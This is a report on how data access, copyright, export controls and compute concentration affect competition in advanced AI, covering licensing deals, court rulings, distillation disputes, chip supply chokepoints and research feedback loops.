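A publisher that can refuse crawlers can sell access to its data. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly known data deals, 24 of them with OpenAI as the buyer. Only 16 of the deals had a published price, and those totaled $677.3 million. The people who wrote the text or took the pictures received almost none of that money.

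The largest news deals are far beyond a small developer's means. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, roughly $250 million over five years. Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026) reported that Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay the same company up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Each deal is worth up to about $50 million a year, 18 times the $2.75 million that the Olmo 3 team estimated for training and evaluating its model. A company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model can afford that price.

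Most licences are non-exclusive, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025). News Corp, for example, has licensed its archive to two of the richest developers, so the ones shut out are those that cannot pay. The New York Times is suing OpenAI but licenses its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including the Washington Post and Le Monde, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other popular ones. Some deals also tie the seller to the buyer. News Corp takes part of its payment as credit for using OpenAI's models, and the more it builds on them, the more it would cost to switch.

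Judging by Fan and colleagues' results, a newcomer that buys none of these archives will have a model with only slightly less general knowledge. Its chatbot may be at a greater disadvantage as a product, because chatbots also look up licensed news to answer questions about current events.

### Copyright: pay, or just buy the book?

Fair use, an exception in American copyright law, lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) sets out the rulings up to early November 2026, which reach different conclusions.

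In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books and could buy and scan printed books to do so, but he did not excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. He added that copying books to train models without permission will often be illegal, so companies will generally need to pay copyright holders.

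The first appeals ruling went the other way. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, so ROSS obtained training examples built from Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges gave weight to the fact that ROSS could have trained on the decisions themselves, which are free. The court also noted that ROSS's tool could not write new text, so the ruling leaves the question open for chatbots. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September 2026 to rule that its own training was fair use.

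The judges disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. The Third Circuit counted it, but according to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), both California judges refused to. Chhabria called the argument circular because authors lose a fee only if they had a right to charge one. A lot of money depends on this question, because every licence a large developer signs is further evidence of a market that its competitors might then have to pay to enter.

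If Alsup's approach prevails, a developer needs only one lawful copy of each book. At an assumed $20 for buying and scanning each one, a million books would cost $20 million. That is a lot for a university, but much less than negotiating with every publisher would cost, and no publisher could refuse. If the Third Circuit's approach extends to chatbots, rights holders and the developers that can afford to pay them gain, while newcomers do worst. Anthropic survived a $1.5 billion settlement, whereas ROSS no longer operates. A rights holder that is also a competitor can refuse to sell at any price, so copyright can keep rivals out. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported that ROSS told the appeals court fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, but ROSS lost.

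A 2019 EU directive, by contrast, lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg upheld the right of the non-profit LAION to copy a photographer's picture while building a data set. A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

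A country's copyright law also applies only within its borders. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that any training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the judge rejected most of what remained, finding that a model that does not store the pictures is not an illegal copy. A developer can therefore choose where to train. The EU has tried to close this gap by requiring anyone who offers general-purpose models there to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, wherever they trained the models.

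### When Meta bought into its rivals' supplier

Companies that supply human-made training data learn what their customers are training models to do. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of one of the largest, Scale AI, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its new AI laboratory. Scale also worked for Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI said it was also ending its work with Scale, and had started doing so before the deal. Scale promised to keep customers' information from Meta. In July it laid off 200 people, 14 percent of its staff.

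The customers took their work to Scale's competitors, such as Surge, Turing and Mercor. Meta had not cut them off from training data, because the specialists who write and grade it can work for several suppliers. In August the news site TechCrunch reported that Meta's own researchers were also using Surge and Mercor, and that some thought Scale's data was poor, which Meta disputed. Meta's share in a supplier therefore gave it very little power to keep rivals from using this kind of data.

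Still, the customers had reason to worry about their secrets, and switching suppliers did not remove the risk. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach, and Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with the company.

### What governments can keep at home

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted access to Americans' bulk sensitive data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and by companies or people they control. Data counts as bulk above a set amount, such as the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000. The rule forbids selling them such data, and forbids any deal that gives them access to bulk genetic data. Employment, investment and supplier contracts that give them access to other bulk data are legal if the company follows federal security requirements. The rule applies even if the records are encrypted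 or the names are removed.

In one of the rule's examples, an American subsidiary of a company from one of the listed countries trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce the records. Knowingly licensing it to the parent company would break the rule. But the rule does not cover ordinary text, code or most factory records, and a company may still sell to buyers in other countries who promise not to resell to the listed ones.

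China controls a wider range of data. A company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data", meaning data that could damage national security or the economy if it leaked. It also needs one before it exports personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers need a standard contract or a certificate, though a 2024 revision exempted many of the smallest.

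Tesla's case shows how these rules can combine with American ones. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla take driving videos out of the country, and that the US government would not let it do the training there. Tesla had the recordings but could not train on them with its main computers. Musk said the company was using videos of Chinese streets from the internet instead. China's rule hindered Tesla but did not stop it from developing a driving system for China.

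Other countries require companies to store data locally. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their data only in India, and it later barred Mastercard from taking new customers for almost a year.

Local storage makes it easier for a government to inspect or seize data, but it does not give local developers the right to train on it. Mastercard's Indian records, for example, still belong to Mastercard and its banks. To use them for AI, the state would have to change the law or strike a deal, combine records kept in incompatible formats, and find chips and engineers. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, notes that countries whose languages are poorly represented in existing data will probably also need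 data gathered elsewhere for some time.

A government that lacks the compute to train on its own data may have to give outsiders access. Ukraine, for example, lets others train on its battlefield data but doesn't let them take it away. Keeping data at home is therefore useful mainly to states that can already process it, though other states can use access to their data to bargain.

### A model's answers are training data

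Developers use good answers to questions in post-training, so every company that sells access to a model also sells its rivals answers they could use for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. American copyright law does little to protect these answers because it requires a human author. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely mainly on terms of use that forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models.

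OpenAI first said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still doing it. The same month, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy how its Gemini model reasons. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

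These numbers come from the accusers, and outsiders cannot check them. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had addressed the earlier accusation in September 2025, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said its base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not added synthetic data on purpose. Critics, including Musk, replied that Anthropic had itself trained on people's work without permission.

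If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in the alleged copying would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.3 percent of the text in Olmo 3's main training mix. That is too little to pre-train a competitive model but a lot for post-training, since DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have made little difference to its models.

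DeepSeek's R1 report shows that a smaller model improved more by learning from a stronger model's answers than by practicing on its own, and that it needed less computing power to do so. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on R1's worked answers, a method called distillation. It trained another copy by having it attempt problems and grading its answers. The distilled copy scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the other copy scored 47.0 percent.

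Factual knowledge transfers less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but tests showed that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. They improved little on subjects that the copied answers did not cover, and a better base model helped much more than extra imitation data. The imitator therefore still has to do its own pre-training, which takes compute, or use somebody else's open-weight model. It also gets none of the teacher's private archives except what the answers reveal, and it can copy only models that are already on sale. A company that depends on distillation will tend to stay slightly behind the leader, and needs other methods to overtake it.

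Developers have responded by watching for suspicious use and checking customers more carefully. Anthropic had already barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from its services in September 2025. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The same month, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with American companies. China's government rejected the accusation. OpenAI has also hidden its reasoning models' full working since 2024, partly for competitive reasons. These measures make copying harder, but a company that sells its model's answers cannot withhold them from everyone.

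### From hardest to easiest to obtain

The table ranks types of data roughly from easiest to hardest to withhold. The middle rankings are debatable, since a badly guarded factory archive is easier to get than a well-guarded set of commissioned tasks. General models learn mostly from the data at the bottom, so a lead in general AI is hard to protect by withholding data alone.

| Kind of data | Main protection | Main weakness |
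|---|---|---|
| Military recordings and other classified data | Secrecy laws and isolated storage | Theft, or a rival army with its own sensors |
| Internal records of factories and laboratories | Possession and trade-secret law | Departing staff, or rivals with similar equipment |
| Records of how people use a service | Only the service collects them | Rivals can win their own users, and courts can order sharing, as in the Google search case |
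| Health, tax and other official records | Privacy and export laws | Many offices and contractors hold copies |
| Tasks commissioned from experts | Exclusive contracts | The same experts can write similar tasks for a rival |
| Books, journals and news archives | Copyright and paywalls | Bought copies, republished text and differing national laws |
| Answers from a model on sale | Terms of use and monitoring | Every customer receives them |
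| The public web | Robots.txt and network blocking | Public archives already hold much of it |

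## How far does control of computing power decide who can build advanced AI?

Computing power is easier to withhold than data, because chips can't be copied as easily as data can. Whoever controls the supply of advanced AI chips can delay rivals and limit how many users those rivals can serve. So far, though, this control has not stopped determined rivals from roughly matching the leader's models some months later.

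### Who hosts the chips, and who owns them

The United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, China 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gives almost the same split for May 2025, with 15 percent for China. These estimates are probably not independent, because the Carnegie paper takes much of its data from Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that the clusters it knew about held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, so China's true share could be rather different.

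More recent counts give no sign that Europe has caught up. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the whole continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of 2026. The world's AI chips already needed over 10 gigawatts in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and companies have installed many more since. Worldwide, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, found data centres suited to advanced AI development in only 32 countries.

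A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google had roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power). These figures include the chips a company owns in any country.

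OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, rent nearly all the chips they use, and Anthropic rents some from Google, whose models compete with its own. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the use of fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Even Google's own AI laboratory probably used slightly under half of Google's chips. A developer can therefore compete at the frontier without owning chips, as long as a chip owner is willing to rent to it.

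### From the lithography machine to the power line

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip. A factory prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and a packaging plant joins the finished processor to stacks of fast memory. Data-centre operators then install thousands of these chips and secure the electricity to run them.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of chokepoints in this supply chain, scores the stages on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration:

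HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one supplier's market share, in percent. Four equal suppliers give a score of 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves out their squares, so the scores are minimums. In advanced packaging, for instance, TSMC's 90 percent share gives 8,100 by itself.

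The shares and scores below are Akimitsu's, as of July 2026.

| Stage | Dominant supplier | Score | Realistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Older machines that print each layer in several passes, at higher cost and with more waste |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan, 92%, almost all TSMC | Not given | Samsung and Intel; for China, SMIC, which is several years behind |
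| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | Samsung and Micron; China's CXMT is trying to catch up |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Amkor, ASE and Intel, with less capacity |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 86% | Not given | Google, AMD and Amazon; for China, Huawei |
| Cloud data centres | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 | Smaller cloud companies, or building one's own |
| Electricity | None | Not measured | Gas turbines on site while waiting for the grid |

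The use of finished models scores only about 1,150, so concentration rises towards the start of the chain. Concentration is also extreme for some raw materials. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which scores 9,804, and processes 90 percent of its rare earths. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024 but suspended the ban in November 2025.

Akimitsu argues that the danger in such cases is losing access to the material altogether. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, tripling its price would raise that cost by only 0.2 percent, but a factory that can't get any gallium can't make the chip.

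A high score doesn't show how long a chokepoint will last. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt, because it built the refineries. Other countries could build them too, given several years and protection from being undercut on price. Producing more gallium would require no new mines, since existing aluminium and zinc plants could recover far more of it than they do. Replacing ASML would be much harder. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that had not yet produced a working chip.

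The scores also depend on how one defines the market. ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet machines, but in 2023 SMIC made a fairly advanced phone processor for Huawei without one. Nvidia's 86 percent presumably leaves out chips that companies design for their own data centres, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips provide almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world's computing power.

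### Why fixed costs favour large developers

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $500 million and the model answers 10 billion requests before a better one replaces it, the developer has to recover 5 cents per answer. A smaller company with the same training cost, whose model answers 100 million requests, would have to recover $5 per answer. Large customers also pay less for chips, because cloud companies give discounts to buyers who sign contracts lasting several years.

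The final training run is only part of the fixed cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and unreleased models. A company that can afford many failed experiments has a better chance of finding the next improvement. But followers can skip many of those experiments once someone publishes the method or shows that it works. High fixed costs therefore do more to keep the leader ahead than to stop others from matching any particular model.

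### What a year's delay costs a data centre

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre to work out what decides where companies build. It adds up twelve years of costs and revenues and the site's estimated value afterwards, giving less weight to later amounts. In the United States, such a site would be worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much different setbacks would reduce that value.

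| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month, or over $2 billion a year. A year's delay would cost the company less than that, because it would also buy its chips later and could still earn most of the revenue afterwards.

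Building quickly therefore matters more than cheap electricity. The paper estimates that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The main delay is the wait for a grid connection, which many American companies shorten by generating electricity from gas on site. These times can change quickly, and one extra year would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model.

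The model has serious limits, many of which the paper describes. It relies mostly on public data, although companies hold the best data. It assumes that a chip earns the same in every country, that data centres use 70 percent of their capacity, and that each new generation of chips is about as profitable as the last. The result also depends heavily on a guess about demand, since raising revenue by 5 percent would increase the site's value by 8.5 percent, more than the cost of a year's delay. The baseline leaves out the recent war between the United States and Iran, and in a scenario with a long war, the Emirates fall from first place to sixth.

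A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train a frontier model today. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was already running more than 200 megawatts of computing in December 2025. A frontier developer delayed by a year could lose customers to a rival with a better model, and the $550 million doesn't include that loss.

Even so, judging by the model, a country could change its share of hosting within a few years by speeding up permits and grid connections. It would still have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers, and chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost.

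### The case that compute decides

Governments can control compute more easily than the other main inputs to AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects whose location and owner a government can track, and that only a few companies can make them. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who say that AI can't be built without chips.

Research on repeated and synthetic text suggests that spare chips can make up for much of a shortage of text, but extra data does not make up for a shortage of chips in the same way.

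Chinese AI companies have rented chips in other countries, redesigned their training around slower hardware and, in some cases, used smuggled chips. This is further evidence that access to chips matters, because the companies would be unlikely to accept the expense and legal risk otherwise.

### Four years of export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The limit applied only to chips that could both calculate fast and exchange data fast with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to fall outside the limit. A year later BIS banned them too, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Nvidia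 then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, so it is still useful for running finished models.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the aim was to delay both China's advanced AI and its chip industry. Investigators had also found TSMC-made processors inside Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei was not allowed to buy from TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these processors through front companies. In January 2025 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required chip factories to check more carefully who their customers were.

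The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then in July agreed to allow them again. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power by the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It limits shipments of each product to China to half of what its maker ships to American customers. Each chip also has to pass through a laboratory in the United States, where it would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The most advanced chips are still banned.

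The controls clearly changed what Chinese companies could buy, and some companies changed how they trained their models as a result. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model describes special code for getting around the H800's slow connections. It is much harder to say how far the controls delayed Chinese AI, because Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began, and for the first year they could legally buy H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s.

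### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. That many chips would provide under 1 percent of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips, so 140,000 would be enough for nearly 70 clusters of that size. Smuggling on this scale could supply several developers without bringing China close to the United States in total computing power.

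Renting chips abroad was easier, because Chinese companies could do it openly. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the controls tightened, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

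In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop this, and it took effect on the 19th. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 of these units, so the limit is around 760 H100s, fewer than the 1,024 chips used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre starts renting them to such a customer. Exports of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now also need a licence, with exceptions for some American companies.

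The rule may be hard to enforce and could fail in court. A Chinese customer can rent through an intermediary, so suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it doubted that the authority already existed. The bill had passed the House of Representatives, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule also has a gap for online retailers and social media companies, whose systems BIS considers less of a threat.

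China's own chips don't yet replace the foreign ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1 to 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. The percentage can fall even while Chinese production grows, because American companies are increasing theirs faster. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC also produces less capable processors and has to discard more of them.

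China's main advantage in computing power is electricity. China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024, so it can run inefficient chips in large numbers if its factories can make enough of them. The government is also spending heavily on its chip industry. If those factories catch up, American export controls will do little to limit China's computing power, and may have encouraged the country to become self-sufficient sooner.

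### The same ability for less computing

Even if the controls work perfectly, the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halves about every eight months, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14. At that rate, a result that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 8 × 10²⁴ in four years:

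5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2^(48/8) = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 64 ≈ 8 × 10²⁴

That is less than eight times the size of the main Olmo 3 run, and it would cost roughly $20 million on the Olmo team's figures. Thousands of companies and most governments could afford that, so no export control could keep the ability from all of them for long.

Better training methods don't necessarily help followers catch up, as Pilz, Heim and Brown explained in 2023. They let a small developer reach an old standard more cheaply, but they also let a large developer get more out of its bigger budget. The leader therefore reaches new abilities first and keeps some advantage for as long as extra compute continues to improve models. Methods that the leader keeps secret also don't reduce anyone else's costs.

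Followers can also avoid the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The first average is lower partly because it includes American open-weight models such as Meta's. Both estimates rely on published tests, which developers can train their models to do well on, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

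Chinese open-weight models are popular. Akimitsu reports that they accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. But OpenRouter's users can easily choose and switch models, and its figures exclude most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Downloaded models also need chips to run, and their users depend on the developers to keep releasing new models.

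### Arriving late, arriving first and running at scale

There is only weak evidence that a shortage of chips prevents a country from building advanced AI. DeepSeek trained V3 for about $5.6 million in computing time, not counting research and earlier experiments. Its R1 model came out in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, and scored about as well on several tests. If a rival only needs a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software or designing a certain kind of molecule, control over compute probably delays it by months, or perhaps a year or two.

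Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that every model to have led its general index of ability since 2023 was American. This fits the view that compute decides who leads but doesn't prove it, because American companies also had more money, an earlier start and many of the most experienced researchers.

The most direct evidence that computing power limits AI developers comes from running models at scale. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped letting customers add credit to their accounts because it was short of server capacity. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research for the next generation, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet demand. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent at most.

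If the United States and China had equally good models and still hosted the same shares of computing power as in 2025, American data centres could run more than five times as many copies of those models as Chinese ones. China could narrow that gap by renting chips abroad or by using smaller models that need less computing power.

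## How could a lead in data and compute become industrial power?

A country that can run more copies of a model than its rivals gains industrial power only if the extra copies earn money, help build better AI, or do useful work in other industries. Each of these could reinforce itself, because revenue buys more chips, AI can help design its successor, and robots could one day build more robots. Developers already use revenue from AI to buy more chips, but this has not let any of them leave its rivals behind. AI has also begun to help with AI research, though how much is hard to measure. Factories that build more factories without human labour do not exist yet.

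### Revenue that buys more compute

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the simplest loop, in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for the next data centres. OpenAI's growth fits this description. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing power had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to over $20 billion. These figures don't show whether compute drove revenue or revenue drove compute, and OpenAI was still spending more than it earned, so investors paid for much of the compute.

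Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why such a loop might favour large developers. One reason is economies of scale, since a developer with more customers can spread the fixed cost of training among them. Another is economies of scope. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, and adapting it to each use costs much less than training it. Its developer can therefore recover the cost of training from many industries, while a company that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the full cost from them.

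Economies of scale limit how many developers can survive. Suppose customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to answer their requests. If keeping up with the frontier costs each developer $2 billion a year, the market can support five developers. If that cost rises to $5 billion, the market can support only two, unless customers' spending also grows. Korinek and Vipra expect both costs and spending to rise, but say it is unclear which will rise faster.

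Korinek and Vipra also compare AI with search engines and social networks, where early competition gave way to one or two dominant firms. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a chatbot's user gains little from other people using it. User data improves models, though they don't think it is the main source of quality. The comparison is stronger for scale, and also for habit, since people are slow to switch in both markets.

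In November 2024 they found very little distance between the leaders. On a site where users compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, OpenAI's best model had a rating 37 points above Google's. The rating system converts a gap of Δ points into a chance of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−37/400)) ≈ 0.55

Users preferred OpenAI's answer about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until almost no margin remains. A developer in that position cannot recover its training costs from customers, so the loop continues only as long as someone else pays them.

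More recent figures also show strong competition. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) estimates that the price of using a language model of a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The number of developers with a model that was the best available at its price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. Akimitsu's concentration score for the use of frontier models is about 1,150, roughly the score of a market divided equally among nine developers.

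The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Much of that money comes from their older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, so a newcomer has to find investors who will match it. Elon Musk found them, and his company xAI had the third-highest-rated model within 17 months of its founding. This suggests that newcomers with billions of dollars can still compete, but it doesn't help those who can't raise that much.

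### AI that speeds up AI research

A laboratory with better AI tools than its rivals may build the next model faster and pull further ahead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and progress becomes too fast for competitors to follow. Segal warns that countries outside the United States and China might then never catch up.

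The loop has to meet several conditions before it produces a lasting lead. Each improvement must help with research more than the remaining problems get harder. The laboratory must use its best tools well before rivals can buy or copy them. And AI must speed up whatever is holding the research back, which may not be programming. Suppose that programming takes 40 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments to run takes the other 60 percent. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

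1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.4 and s = 10, the overall speedup is 1.56. Even instantaneous programming would raise it to only 1.67, because the experiments would take as long as before. More chips would shorten the wait for experiments, so this loop favours developers that already have a lot of compute.

Measurements of the effect are poor. Google said in 2024 that AI generated over a quarter of its new code, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster its programmers worked. In a trial published in July 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Anthropic's staff estimated an average productivity gain of 50 percent in an August 2025 survey, but METR's result is a good reason not to rely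 on such estimates.

The tools have improved since that trial. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers who returned for a follow-up took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the margin of error included a slowdown. Some had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain was probably larger. AI very likely speeds up programming now, but these trials cannot show whether it speeds up the discovery of better AI, let alone whether one laboratory gains more than its rivals.

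### Doing skilled work in other industries

AI could also add to industrial power by doing the work of engineers, accountants or chemists, or by letting each of them do more. A country would gain *relative* to others only if its companies used AI better than foreign companies did, or if foreigners couldn't buy equally good AI.

Developers can already favour some customers. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra say this gave those companies an advantage over their competitors. A developer that permanently reserved its best model for its own businesses or a few partners might turn a lead in AI into a lead in banking or medicine. But it would give up the revenue from all other customers, and a competitor with a slightly worse model could sell to them instead.

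According to the OECD, countries without leading developers can still become more productive by using foreign AI. But they would receive only a small part of the developers' profits, and their suppliers could raise prices or cut them off. A country could therefore gain a lot from AI while becoming more dependent on foreign suppliers.

### What police cameras did for Chinese AI firms

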